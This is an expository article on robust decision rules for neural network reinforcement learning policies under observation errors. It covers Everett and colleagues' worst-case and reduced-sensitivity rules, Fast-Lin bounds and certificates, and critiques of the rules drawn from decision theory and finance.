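# Sensitivity-based robustness for neural network policies: choosing actions whose value depends little on input errors

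## Policies that act on inputs they cannot fully trust

A neural network policy is a trained network that turns an observation, such as a camera image, into an action, such as a steering command. Sensitivity-based robustness is one way to protect such a policy when its observations may be wrong. The agent estimates how much each action's value would change if the observation were slightly off, and penalizes actions whose value would change a lot. Everett, Lütjens and How (2020) proposed a rule of this kind in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, alongside a simpler rule that picks the action with the best guaranteed worst case. They accepted that the sensitivity-based rule might reduce performance somewhat. The question is what an agent gains and loses by preferring actions whose value depends little on input errors.

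Suppose a neural network drives a car along a two-lane motorway, behind a slower car in the same lane. The sensors measure the slower car as 20 metres ahead, but it is really 18 metres ahead. The network has to choose an action based on the 20-metre reading.

### States, actions and Q-values

Engineers usually build these policies by reinforcement learning, which trains an agent through rewards. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the state, which is the actual situation (where both cars are and how fast they move), from the observation, which is the sensor readings. At each time step the agent chooses an action, here staying in lane or changing lane. It then receives a reward, a number that scores what just happened. The reward might be a small positive number for every second of progress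 and a large negative one for a crash.

The agent's goal is a high return, the sum of the rewards to come, with later ones counting for less. If r₀, r₁, r₂, … are the rewards at successive steps, the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a crash 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as a crash now.

The Q-value Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to estimate Q-values from the pixels of seven video games. Their deep Q-network, or DQN, takes the state as input and outputs the Q-values of all actions in a single pass, and the agent picks the action with the highest. Training uses the Bellman equation, which states that the Q-value of an action should equal the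 immediate reward plus γ times the highest Q-value in the next state. The algorithm samples stored experiences and adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between the two sides of this equation.

Everett and colleagues use "Q-value" to mean the network's estimate of an action's expected return, rather than the true expected return. This estimate can be wrong even when the sensor readings are exactly right.

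Other networks output the action directly, without computing Q-values. Some give a probability for each action, while others give a number such as a steering angle, which suits choices too fine-grained to list. Training often uses a second network, the critic, to estimate values, but the finished policy chooses without it, so a rule that compares Q-values cannot be applied directly. For networks that choose from a list of actions, Everett and colleagues compare the network's raw action scores instead.

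### The states behind an observation

Say the distance reading is never off by more than 2 metres. Then a reading of 20 means that the true distance lies somewhere between 18 and 22. All the states that could lie behind an observation form the perturbation set. For an observation o with components o₁, o₂ and so on, the usual choice is every state s with

|sᵢ − oᵢ| ≤ εᵢ for every component i,

where the radius εᵢ is the largest error that component i can have.

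This box-shaped set comes from the ℓ∞ norm, which measures an error by its largest component, so every input may be off by its full radius at the same time. The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of the errors, so when the total is limited, a large error in one component leaves less room for error in the others. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) shows both kinds of attack in the video game Pong. The ℓ∞ attack shifts the brightness of the pixels by amounts too small to see, while the ℓ1 attack concentrates the change in a few pixels and creates a fake ball below the real one.

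Many papers use a single ε for all inputs, which works for images because every pixel has the same scale. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, allow each pixel an error of 1/255, or one step of grey, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. A single ε does not work for the car, whose inputs have different scales. A radius of 2 fits the distance reading in metres, but it would also allow a speed error of 2 metres per second and let the camera image be replaced by any other. A radius of 1/255 suits the pixels but would limit the position error to 4 millimetres. One fix is to rescale the inputs first, as Zhang and colleagues do for simulated robots. Everett and colleagues instead give each input its own radius, which can be zero. In their simulated collision-avoidance task, only the other agent's position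 was uncertain.

Real sensor errors rarely have a hard limit. For a bell-shaped error, Everett and colleagues suggest a radius of two standard deviations, which engineers can get from the sensor's datasheet. That radius covers about 95% of the errors in a single measurement. A box built from such radii contains all the errors at once less often, about 91% of the time for two independent measurements and about 63% for ten.

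### Noise, attackers and how to score a policy

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the danger with a car that may drive into a wall because its satellite position is slightly off. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) addresses the same problem for small drones that must keep apart while satellite positioning is degraded. In both cases only the observation is wrong. The error does not move the vehicles or obstacles, and their motion still follows from their true positions. Ice on the road would be a different kind of change, because it alters what the actions do.

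Schott and colleagues point out that an error in the observation does harm only if it changes the action. The harm can then spread, because a car, for example, ends up somewhere else and makes its next decision from there. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes errors compounding this way over a run, unlike in ordinary supervised learning tasks such as labeling pictures.

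Random noise pushes a reading in a different direction at each moment, and much of it is harmless, but an adversary picks the most damaging error it can find within the perturbation set. Most such attacks use a gradient, which measures how a tiny change in each input would shift the network's output. The attacker shifts the inputs in the directions that favour a bad action, in one step or several small ones. This requires access to the network's weights or to a substitute network trained on the same task. Huang and colleagues found that attacks built on a substitute were weaker but still did considerable damage in most of the games they tested.

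Researchers measure the damage by comparing a policy's clean return, the total reward it earns with correct observations, with its attacked return, the total it earns with perturbed ones. These totals are usually undiscounted. Zhang and colleagues trained a policy for a simulated one-legged robot, Hopper, whose clean return was about 3,168. Random noise reduced the return to 2,915, while the strongest attack, with the same radius, reduced it to 734. Everett and colleagues saw the same pattern in a policy that balances a pole on a cart for up to 200 steps. Its return fell from 200 to 105 under an attack of radius 0.075, but only to 145 under random noise of radius 0.5, nearly seven times as large.

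A weak attack can make a policy look more robust than it is. An older attack left the same Hopper policy with a return of 1,799, which made it seem much more robust than it was. The clean return matters too. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) compared attacked with clean return over a range of attack sizes. In a lunar-landing game, an undefended DQN kept 79% of its clean return under a single-step attack, and an agent with continuous controls kept 59% under a multi-step one. In a highway driving simulator, all three agents kept about 97% or more. A high percentage does not necessarily mean that an agent is robust or performs well. One highway agent kept exactly 100% under every attack, as would a policy that ignored its input. One lunar agent did better under attack than without it because it had barely learned the task.

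A certificate is a computed bound that holds for every perturbation in the assumed set, including ones that no attacker has tried. A policy can withstand the attacks it is tested on without having a certificate. One of the Pong policies that Zhang and colleagues trained for robustness kept a perfect score of 21 under attack, but their method could not certify any of its actions as unchangeable. The policy may well have been robust even though the method could not prove it.

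Certificates also differ in what they bound. Zhang and colleagues count the share of actions that no allowed perturbation can change. Everett and colleagues bound how much value the chosen action can lose compared with the best action for the true state. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) is about guarantees for a whole policy's performance. None of these guarantees applies when the error is larger than assumed, so a certificate for errors up to 2 metres gives no protection against an error of 3 metres. A bound on Q-values also covers only the network's predictions, which may be wrong.

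### Value sensitivity and decision sensitivity

In the earlier example, the reading is 20 metres and the true distance is anywhere from 18 to 22. The table gives invented Q-values for the two actions on two kinds of road, and these values vary linearly between the distances shown. An action's width is its highest Q-value minus its lowest over the perturbation set.

| Road | Action | 18 m | 20 m | 22 m | Width |
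| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heavy rain | Stay in lane | 4 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Heavy rain | Change lane | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Dry and quiet | Stay in lane | 4.90 | 5.00 | 5.10 | 0.20 |
| Dry and quiet | Change lane | 4.95 | 4.95 | 4.95 | 0 |

Value sensitivity is how much the value of a fixed action changes when the input changes. Decision sensitivity is how easily a change of input makes the policy choose a different action. In the rain, value sensitivity is high for both actions. But staying in lane is better by 3 at every distance, so no error within the set can change the choice, and decision sensitivity is zero. On the dry road, the values barely change with distance, but the agent stays in lane at 20 metres and changes lane at 18. A wrong choice there does little harm, since an agent that stays when the true distance is 18 metres loses only 0.05.

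*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Robust and Smooth Policy* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2020) formally defines decision sensitivity as the largest difference between the policy's outputs over the perturbation set, and value sensitivity as the largest squared difference between the Q-values of the same action. The reduced-sensitivity rule of Everett and colleagues penalises width, which is value sensitivity. Some training methods reduce decision sensitivity instead. For example, the DQN penalty of Zhang and colleagues is meant to keep the highest-valued action the same when the input is perturbed. A result about the drawbacks of one kind of sensitivity does not necessarily apply to the other.

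The two are linked through the action gap, which *Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2015) defines as the difference in value between the best and second-best actions. If an input error changes each Q-value by at most δ, the gap shrinks by at most 2δ, because at worst the best action loses δ and the runner-up gains δ. The choice can therefore change only where the original gap was at most 2δ. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (2026) uses the same factor of two for errors that arise during learning. *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes how policy changes gather near the boundaries between regions where different actions are best.

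The bound can rule out a switch but cannot show that one will happen. In the rain, δ is 2 and the gap is 3, which is less than 2δ = 4, so the bound does not rule out a switch. Even so, no switch happens, because the two values rise and fall together.

For continuous actions such as a steering angle, *Stabilizing the Q-Gradient Field for Policy Smoothness in Actor-Critic Methods* (2026) derives how far the best action moves when the state does. At the best action a*, the slope of Q with respect to the action is zero. If the state shifts a little, a* has to move to bring the slope back to zero. For a single state variable and a single action variable, that gives

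da*/ds = −(∂²Q/∂a∂s) / (∂²Q/∂a²).

The best angle changes a lot with the state where the peak of Q is flat, or where the state strongly affects Q's slope with respect to the angle. The formula does not include ∂Q/∂s, the rate at which Q itself changes with the state.

A large width can also have different causes. A distance of 18 metres may really be more dangerous than one of 22, in which case the width reflects a fact about the road, or the network may give erratic values to nearly identical inputs. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observed in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* that the true state and the perturbed one usually share the same best action, and that attacks on a DQN succeed anyway. At least some of the sensitivity therefore comes from the network rather than the task. Marking down a wide action avoids a risk when the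 danger is real, but if the network is erratic, the agent may be turning down an action that was fine at every distance.

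## The worst-case rule and the reduced-sensitivity rule

Both rules apply after a network has finished learning its Q-values from correct observations in the usual way. When the agent is in use, separate software reads the network's weights, computes a range of Q-values for each action over the perturbation set, and picks an action from those ranges. Lütjens, Everett and How (2019) introduced the worst-case rule in *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* as an add-on to an ordinary DQN, and called the method CARRL. In their longer 2020 paper, Everett and colleagues added the reduced-sensitivity rule and a certificate for the chosen action.

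Earlier tools for checking neural networks tested only whether any perturbation in the set could change the network's decision. That helps with an image classifier, because an operator can put a doubtful picture aside. A car on a motorway has to act at every time step, so it also needs a way to choose what to do when its preferred action is doubtful. CARRL therefore compares all the actions over the whole set. The designer chooses the set's radius, which may differ from the size of the real errors.

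### How CARRL bounds a Q-value

The worst-case value Q_L of an action is its lowest Q-value over the perturbation set. If the set is finite, the agent can find Q_L by checking every state in it. In a Pong experiment, Everett and colleagues considered only errors that move the ball by a whole number of pixels, up to a limit, so the agent could run the network once for each possible ball position. A distance reading, however, can be wrong by any amount up to its perturbation radius, so the agent can't check every possible state.

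The difficulty lies in the network's neurons. Each one computes a weighted sum z of its inputs plus a constant. In the networks that CARRL handles, it then applies a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which outputs z if z is positive (on) and 0 otherwise (off). A ReLU may be on for some states in the set and off for others, and every extra neuron can double the number of on-off combinations. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) cites an exact method that can take a few hours to check a single input to a network with 300 hidden neurons. The paper also proves that unless P = NP, meaning that a large class of seemingly hard problems has fast solutions, no fast algorithm can even approximate the smallest harmful ℓ1 perturbation to within a factor of 0.99 ln n, where n is the number of neurons.

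CARRL instead uses a lower bound, Q_l, that is guaranteed not to exceed Q_L. It computes this bound with Fast-Lin, the method that Weng and colleagues developed for image classifiers. Fast-Lin starts with an interval for each input, the reading plus or minus its radius. From these intervals it computes a lower limit l and an upper limit u for each neuron's sum z. The next step depends on the signs of l and u.

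- If l and u are both positive, the neuron is active, and its output equals z for every state in the set.
- If both are negative, the neuron is inactive, and its output is always 0.
- If l is negative and u is positive, the neuron is undecided. Its output bends somewhere inside the interval, so no straight line matches it. Fast-Lin encloses it between two parallel lines:

(u / (u − l)) · z ≤ max(0, z) ≤ (u / (u − l)) · (z − l)

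The upper line joins the ReLU's outputs at the two ends of the interval, which are 0 and u. The lower line has the same slope and passes through the origin.

A small invented network illustrates the calculation. Its two inputs, x₁ and x₂, have readings of 2 and 1 and radii of 1 and 0.5. Three neurons produce outputs h₁, h₂ and h₃, and the Q-value of one action is h₁ − h₂ + h₃.

| Neuron | Sum z | Interval from l to u | Status | Output h |
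| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | x₁ + x₂ | 1.5 to 4.5 | Active | Exactly z₁ |
| 2 | x₁ − 2x₂ | −2 to 2 | Undecided | Between 0.5z₂ and 0.5z₂ + 1 |
| 3 | −x₁ − x₂ | −4.5 to −1.5 | Inactive | Exactly 0 |

A lower bound on Q needs the highest possible h₂, because h₂ enters with a minus sign. Putting in the upper line gives

Q ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − (0.5(x₁ − 2x₂) + 1) = 0.5x₁ + 2x₂ − 1.

Replacing the bends with lines leaves a linear function of the inputs. In a network with many layers, Fast-Lin computes the intervals one layer at a time, treating each neuron as if it were the output. It then works backwards from the real output, multiplying the weights together and choosing the upper or lower line for each undecided neuron according to the sign of its combined weight. The result for each action has the same form, Q(s, a) ≥ c·s + d, where c holds one slope per input and d is a constant.

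The minimum of a linear function over the perturbation set takes no searching. In the example, the function equals 2 at the readings. At worst, x₁ is lower by its full radius, which costs 0.5 × 1, and x₂ is too, which costs 2 × 0.5. The total drop is 1.5, so Q_l = 0.5. The general formula for an observation o is

Q_l(o, a) = c·o + d − ‖ε ⊙ c‖_q, with 1/p + 1/q = 1.

Here ε ⊙ c multiplies each slope by the radius of its input, and p is the norm that defines the perturbation set. The q-norm is the dual of the p-norm and gives the largest change in a linear function within the set. For the box-shaped ℓ∞ set, q is 1 and the formula adds up the separate drops, as above. For an ℓ1 set, q is ∞ and only the largest drop counts, because an attacker with a limited total perturbation does the most damage by applying all of it to the most damaging input. In the example, the total drop would be 1 instead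 of 1.5. Lütjens and colleagues added the separate radii to Fast-Lin.

### How loose the bounds are

The same procedure with the opposite choice of lines gives the upper bound Q_u, which is 4.5 in the example. The computed range therefore runs from 0.5 to 4.5 and has width 4, while the true range, 1.5 to 4.5, has width 3.

This excess comes from the undecided neuron. Fast-Lin's upper and lower bounds on an action share the same slopes c, which splits the computed width into two parts:

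Q_u − Q_l = 2‖ε ⊙ c‖_q + slack.

Each undecided neuron increases the slack by the absolute value of its combined weight times the absolute value of l. In the example, the slack is 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the rest is 2 × 1.5 = 3. If every neuron is active or inactive, the slack is zero and both bounds are exact. A larger perturbation set widens the intervals, which tends to leave more neurons undecided and the lines further from the ReLU. In Everett and colleagues' plots for their collision-avoidance task, the bounds lay close to the sampled Q-values when the uncertainty in the other agent's position was small. At the largest uncertainty plotted, the lowest sampled Q-value of one action was 0.3 and the computed bound was 0.16.

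Weng and colleagues report that Fast-Lin's bounds are within about 10% of those from slower approximate methods that use linear programming. Exact answers were available only for very small networks, and there the error size that Fast-Lin could certify as harmless was two to three times too small. Lütjens and colleagues, however, describe Fast-Lin's bound as within 10% of the true one.

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) got tighter bounds in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* by giving the lower line its own slope, which is 1 when u is at least |l| and 0 otherwise. This increased the certified error size by up to 26% and took roughly twice the computing time. Everett and colleagues left this change for later work, but they tested whether tighter bounds would alter the agent's actions. When they replaced Fast-Lin with a linear program, the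 worst-case rule gave the same action on more than 99% of time steps for radii below 0.1, but the choices diverged at larger radii.

The bounds are fast enough to compute at every step, at least for small networks. Computing them raised the time per decision from 0.24 to 0.68 milliseconds for the pole-balancing network, which has two layers of four neurons, and from 0.30 to 1.85 milliseconds for the collision-avoidance network, which has two layers of 64 neurons and eleven possible actions.

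### The worst-case rule and its certificate

The worst-case rule picks the action with the highest worst-case value, and CARRL applies it with Q_l in place of Q_L. Suppose a car behind a slower vehicle can overtake, follow or stop, with these invented Q-values:

| Action | Value at the reading | Worst case Q_L | Best case Q_U | Width |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overtake | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
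| Follow | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Stop | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

The ordinary rule of a DQN treats the reading as correct and selects overtaking. The worst-case rule selects following, because following has the highest worst-case value, 0.40. If the reading is correct, the value of following is 0.30 lower than that of overtaking. With a radius of zero, each range shrinks to a single number, and the worst-case rule also selects overtaking.

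Everett and colleagues state that the worst-case rule never picks an action whose value in some possible state is lower than another action's value in every possible state. Overtaking could be worth only 0.30, while following is always worth at least 0.40, so the agent will not overtake. Computed bounds remove this guarantee, because a loose bound could make a safe action look bad. CARRL still makes the same choice as the exact rule if the computed bounds rank the actions in the same order as the exact worst-case values.

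A simpler precaution is to treat the other vehicle as large enough to cover every position it might occupy. Everett and colleagues tried this in two collision-avoidance situations. The network's Q-values for the enlarged obstacle were even lower than the computed worst-case bounds, so enlarging the obstacle was more cautious than using the bounds.

The certificate limits how much Q-value the agent loses by not knowing the true state. If s₀ is the true state, a is the chosen action and a** is the best action in s₀, then

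Q(s₀, a**) − Q(s₀, a) ≤ max over b of Q_u(o, b) − Q_l(o, a).

The certificate holds because the true state is in the perturbation set. At that state, the best action's value is at most that action's upper bound, and so at most the highest upper bound of any action. The chosen action's value is at least its own lower bound. The difference between the two values is therefore at most the highest upper bound minus the chosen action's lower bound, which is the certificate. If the computed bounds in the example are exact, the certificate for following is 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55.

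This proof doesn't depend on how the agent chose its action, so the certificate holds for any action. The certificate is 0.65 for overtaking and 0.70 for stopping. The highest upper bound is 0.95 whichever action the agent chooses, so the certificate is smallest for the action with the highest Q_l, which is the action CARRL picks.

The certificate can be far larger than the real loss. In the earlier heavy-rain example, the value of staying in lane ranged from 4 to 8 and that of changing lane from 1 to 5, with staying better by 3 at every distance. An agent that stays therefore loses nothing, but its certificate is 8 − 4 = 4. This is partly because the formula compares the highest value of staying with its lowest, although the two cannot occur at once. Comparing staying only with changing lane gives 5 − 4 = 1. Bounding the difference between the two actions' values directly is better still.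 Weng and colleagues do this for image classes by subtracting one output's final weights from the other's. In the rain example, the value of changing lane minus that of staying is −3 at every distance, which proves that the loss is zero.

Such refinements can also change which action has the smallest certificate. In the overtaking example, leaving the chosen action out of the maximum keeps the certificate for following at 0.55 but lowers the certificate for overtaking to 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. The worst-case rule therefore minimizes the certificate that Everett and colleagues define, but not necessarily a sharper one.

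Everett and colleagues use "verification" only for a proof that no perturbation in the set can change the decision. The policy in the earlier dry-road example would fail verification, yet its certificate for changing lane is only 5.10 − 4.95 = 0.15.

### What the certificate takes for granted

The certificate is calculated from the network's Q-values, which Everett and colleagues assume equal the true optimal values, though they acknowledge that real training does not quite achieve this. If every Q-value is within α of the truth, they suggest widening each range by α at both ends. The worst-case choice stays the same, since all the lower bounds fall equally, but the certificate grows by 2α. With α = 0.05, the certificate for following would rise from 0.55 to 0.65. In practice nobody knows α, and the error may be largest in states that were rare in training. A cautious agent can end up in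 such states, which Everett and colleagues give as a partial explanation for CARRL's poor results with very large radii.

The certificate also covers only one decision. Optimal Q-values are calculated as if the agent will see the true state and act optimally from the next step on. If its readings stay unreliable, it may lose value at every step. When the Q-values are optimal, losing at most c per step adds up to a discounted total loss of at most c/(1 − γ). With c = 0.55 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 55, which is useless in a task where no return exceeds 1.

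### The reduced-sensitivity rule

Everett and colleagues give the second rule only a short section of the 2020 paper, and all the paper's experiments use the worst-case rule. The reduced-sensitivity rule chooses

a_RS = argmax over a of [ Q_L(o, a) − λ · (Q_U(o, a) − Q_L(o, a)) ].

The first term is the worst-case value, and the bracket after λ is the width. The designer sets the sensitivity weight λ to zero or a positive number. The score also equals (1 + λ)Q_L − λQ_U, so for any positive λ, a higher best-case value Q_U lowers an action's score.

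At λ = 0 the penalty disappears, leaving the worst-case rule. Recovering the ordinary DQN rule would also require a radius of zero. As λ grows without limit, the agent picks the action with the smallest width, however low its worst-case value. With a fixed list of actions, a large enough finite λ already has this effect.

In the overtaking example, the scores are 0.30 − 0.65λ for overtaking, 0.40 − 0.30λ for following and 0.25 − 0.05λ for stopping.

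| λ | Overtake | Follow | Stop | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.25 | Follow |
| 0.3 | 0.105 | 0.31 | 0.235 | Follow |
| 0.6 | −0.09 | 0.22 | 0.22 | Tie |
| 1 | −0.35 | 0.10 | 0.20 | Stop |

The agent never overtakes, because overtaking has a lower worst case and a larger width than following. It switches from following to stopping when 0.40 − 0.30λ = 0.25 − 0.05λ, which gives λ = 0.15/0.25 = 0.6. Above that weight it stops, even though the best-case value of stopping (0.30) is lower than the worst-case value of following (0.40).

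### What a smaller width costs

The definition of the rule limits how much worst-case value the agent can give up. Let a* be the worst-case choice, and write w(a) for the width of action a. Since a_RS has the highest penalized score,

Q_L(a_RS) − λw(a_RS) ≥ Q_L(a*) − λw(a*).

Rearranging gives

Q_L(a*) − Q_L(a_RS) ≤ λ · (w(a*) − w(a_RS)).

The loss in worst-case value is at most λ times the reduction in width. When the car stops instead of following, its worst-case value falls by 0.15 and the width falls by 0.25. At λ = 0.6 the limit on the loss is 0.15, equal to the actual loss, and at λ = 1 it is 0.25.

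A designer can use a looser version of this limit before knowing which action the rule will pick. Because widths cannot be negative, the agent never gives up more worst-case value than λ times the width of the worst-case choice. Here that choice is following, which has a width of 0.30, so a designer willing to lose at most 0.05 of worst-case value could set λ to about 0.17. The same λ would allow a larger loss where the worst-case choice had a larger width.

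The same argument applies when the designer raises the weight from λ₁ to λ₂. The chosen action's width and worst-case value each either fall or stay the same. If the choice changes, the loss in worst-case value is between λ₁ and λ₂ times the reduction in width. λ therefore sets how much worst-case value the agent will give up for each unit of width it removes.

The certificate gets worse by exactly the worst-case value given up, because only its second term depends on the chosen action. In the example, it rises from 0.55 for following to 0.70 for stopping. An agent that uses the reduced-sensitivity rule can still report a valid certificate, but it will never be smaller than CARRL's, so reducing sensitivity to the input does not improve the guarantee on the value lost.

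The limit does not apply to the nominal value, which is the Q-value if the reading is correct. Everett and colleagues describe λ as trading "nominal performance" against sensitivity, but the formula does not contain the nominal value. By stopping instead of following, the car gives up 0.60 − 0.28 = 0.32 of nominal value, which is more than λ times the 0.25 saved in width, even at λ = 1. The best case falls further, from 0.70 to 0.30. This loss of 0.40 is the sum of the 0.15 lost in the worst case and the 0.25 saved in width.

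### Using computed bounds in the reduced-sensitivity rule

In practice the agent would use Q_l and Q_u here too, which Everett and colleagues say gives a "coarser estimate" of sensitivity. Loose bounds do more harm in this rule than in the worst-case rule. If an action's lower bound is too low by e and its upper bound is too high by f, the worst-case rule scores the action too low by e, while the reduced-sensitivity rule scores it too low by (1 + λ)e + λf, because the error in the lower bound counts in both the worst-case value and the width.

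This can change the decision. At λ = 0.5 and with exact values, following scores 0.25 and stopping 0.225, so the car follows. Suppose the computed range for following is 0.38 to 0.72 instead of 0.40 to 0.70, while the other ranges are exact. The score for following drops to 0.38 − 0.5 × 0.34 = 0.21, and the car stops. The worst-case rule would still choose following, since its lower bound of 0.38 is well above the others, 0.30 and 0.25. Correctly ranked lower bounds are therefore enough for CARRL to match the exact worst-case choice, but not enough for the reduced-sensitivity rule to match its own exact choice. The 99% agreement between Fast-Lin and the linear program was for the worst-case rule and could be lower under the reduced-sensitivity rule.

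If every range is too wide by the same amount at each end, every score falls by the same number and the agent still chooses the same action. The same is true of the allowance of α for imperfect training. The excess width becomes a problem when it differs between actions, which happens when the undecided neurons matter more for one action than for another. The agent then avoids an action partly because its value is hard to bound.

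The limit on the agent's loss still holds if computed values replace exact ones throughout, so the loss in Q_l is at most λ times the reduction in computed width. But a smaller computed width does not guarantee a smaller true width.

When raw action scores stand in for Q-values, either rule could also lead to different choices for two networks that behave identically. A network's action probabilities depend only on the differences between its scores, so adding the same number to every score in a state leaves the policy unchanged. But if that number varies from state to state, it changes each score's minimum and width over the perturbation set. Q-values cannot be shifted this way, because each one is supposed to equal an actual expected return.

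## What the rule implies for a single decision

From a reading of 20 metres, the agent can infer that the slower car is 18 to 22 metres ahead, but not which of those distances are more likely. Decision theorists call this choice under ignorance and have studied it since the 1940s. Much of their work concerns rules that, like the reduced-sensitivity rule, score an action by its best and worst cases. We assume for now that the network's Q-values are correct and that the agent can compute their exact range.

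### A negative weight on the best case

The worst-case rule is the maximin criterion of the statistician Abraham Wald. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, quotes Wald's view that the criterion is reasonable when the decision maker has no probabilities for the states, and also quotes the statistician Leonard Savage, who in 1951 called it "ultrapessimistic".

The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested a compromise in the same year, which the essay *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) describes. The decision maker chooses a weight α for the best case and gives the remaining weight to the worst:

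Hurwicz score = α · best case + (1 − α) · worst case.

Hurwicz's formula, (1 − α)Q_L + αQ_U, is maximin when α = 0 and counts only the best case when α = 1. The reduced-sensitivity score, (1 + λ)Q_L − λQ_U, is the same formula with α = −λ. In the overtaking example, an agent using this formula overtakes if α is above about 0.29, follows if α is between −0.6 and 0.29, and stops if α is below −0.6.

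Hurwicz only allowed values of α from 0 to 1. Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, restates a theorem that explains why, from the mathematician John Milnor, whose *Games Against Nature* (1951) is a study of such criteria. The theorem starts from a list of conditions:

- The decision maker ranks the actions consistently, whichever others are available.
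- The labels of the states don't matter.
- Splitting one state into several identical ones doesn't matter.
- Rescaling all the values, or adding the same number to all of them, doesn't matter.
- The ranking has no sudden jumps as the values change.
- The decision maker never chooses an action that is worse than another in every state, a condition that Milnor calls strong domination.

Only Hurwicz rules with α between 0 and 1 satisfy all of these conditions. The condition on splitting states is the one that expresses ignorance. It suits a perturbation set because the choice shouldn't depend on whether the designer divides the range from 18 to 22 metres into five slices or fifty.

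The reduced-sensitivity rule satisfies every condition except strong domination, the condition that limits α. For example, an action worth 0 in one state and 1 in another has a Hurwicz score of α, so it ties with an action worth α in every state. If α is negative, the decision maker treats the first action as no better than a guaranteed value lower than either of its possible outcomes.

### Choosing an action that is worse in every state

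Any positive λ can lead the agent to choose an action that is worse in every state. The action worth 0 or 1 has a reduced-sensitivity score of 0 − λ · 1 = −λ. A second action, worth −λ/2 in every state, has zero width, so its score is −λ/2, which is higher. The agent therefore picks the second action, even though the first is better in both states. This result doesn't depend on negative values, because adding the same number to every value raises both scores equally.

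The overtaking example has the same fault. When λ is above 0.6, the agent stops (worth at most 0.30) instead of following (worth at least 0.40), so it loses at least 0.10 for every position of the other car in the perturbation set.

There is a limit to how bad this can get. Suppose the agent rejects an action that is better than its choice by at least δ in every state. The rejected action's worst case is then higher by at least δ. The rule never gives up more worst-case value than λ times the width it saves, so δ can't exceed that either. If all the Q-values lie in a range of size R, it follows that

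δ ≤ λR / (1 + λ).

With λ = 0.1, the loss is guaranteed to be at most about 9% of the range, but with λ = 1 it can reach half the range. A small λ therefore limits the size of this kind of mistake but doesn't prevent it.

Ordinary Hurwicz rules have a milder version of the problem, as *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020) points out. An action worth 0, 0 and 1 in three states has the same best and worst cases as one worth 0, 1 and 1, so the two tie for every α. Yet the second weakly dominates the first, meaning that it is never worse and is sometimes better, and Manski calls the advice to respect dominance "close to universally accepted". The reduced-sensitivity rule can rank a dominated action above the one that dominates it. At any positive λ, it ranks an action worth 0 in all three states above the one worth 0, 1 and 1.

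### The same mistake in finance

The philosopher Schwarz thinks real agents can always assign probabilities to the possible states, and he calls all the rules for deciding without them "terrible". If a sensor's error distribution is known, the agent could use it to average each action's Q-value over the possible states. Choosing the action with the highest average never selects one that is worse than another in every state, because such an action also has a lower average. But if the agent subtracts a penalty for how much the Q-value varies across states, it can select such an action again.

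Investors have long used such a penalty in the mean-variance model, which scores a prospect by its average payoff minus a multiple of its variance. *Portfolio Selection with Monotone Mean-Variance Preferences* (Maccheroni, Marinacci and colleagues, 2004) gives an example with four equally likely states and a multiple of 1.

| Prospect | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | Mean | Variance | Score |
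| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| f | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| g | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2.75 | 2.19 | 0.56 |

The investor prefers f, although g pays the same in three states and more in the fourth. Adding 0.1 to each of g's payoffs makes it better than f in every state, but raises its score to only 0.66. The reduced-sensitivity rule also ranks f higher for any positive λ, since f scores 1 − 3λ and g scores 1 − 4λ. Even with 0.1 added to each payoff, g scores lower than f if λ is above 0.1.

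The effect on a portfolio can be large. In another of their examples, a risky asset in its best state returns 1.05 per unit invested, and the mean-variance investor borrows to put 2.08 times their wealth into it. If the best-state return rises to 3 and nothing else changes, the investor puts in only 0.06 times their wealth.

Maccheroni and colleagues repair the model by giving each prospect the highest mean-variance score of any prospect that never pays more. This amounts to lowering all payoffs above a cap to the cap, then scoring the result. In the table, the cap is 2.5 for both prospects, so both become 1, 2, 2.5 and 2.5 and score 1.625. The investor no longer prefers f to g but is indifferent between them. Wang and Chen (2024), in *Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection*, extend the repair to a class of preferences that always favor a prospect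 that sometimes pays more and never pays less.

The same repair removes the width penalty from the reduced-sensitivity rule, which leaves the worst-case rule. If a set of payoffs never exceeds an action's Q-values, its worst case is at most Q_L, and so is its score. A constant payoff of Q_L has zero width and therefore scores exactly Q_L, so the repaired score is Q_L.

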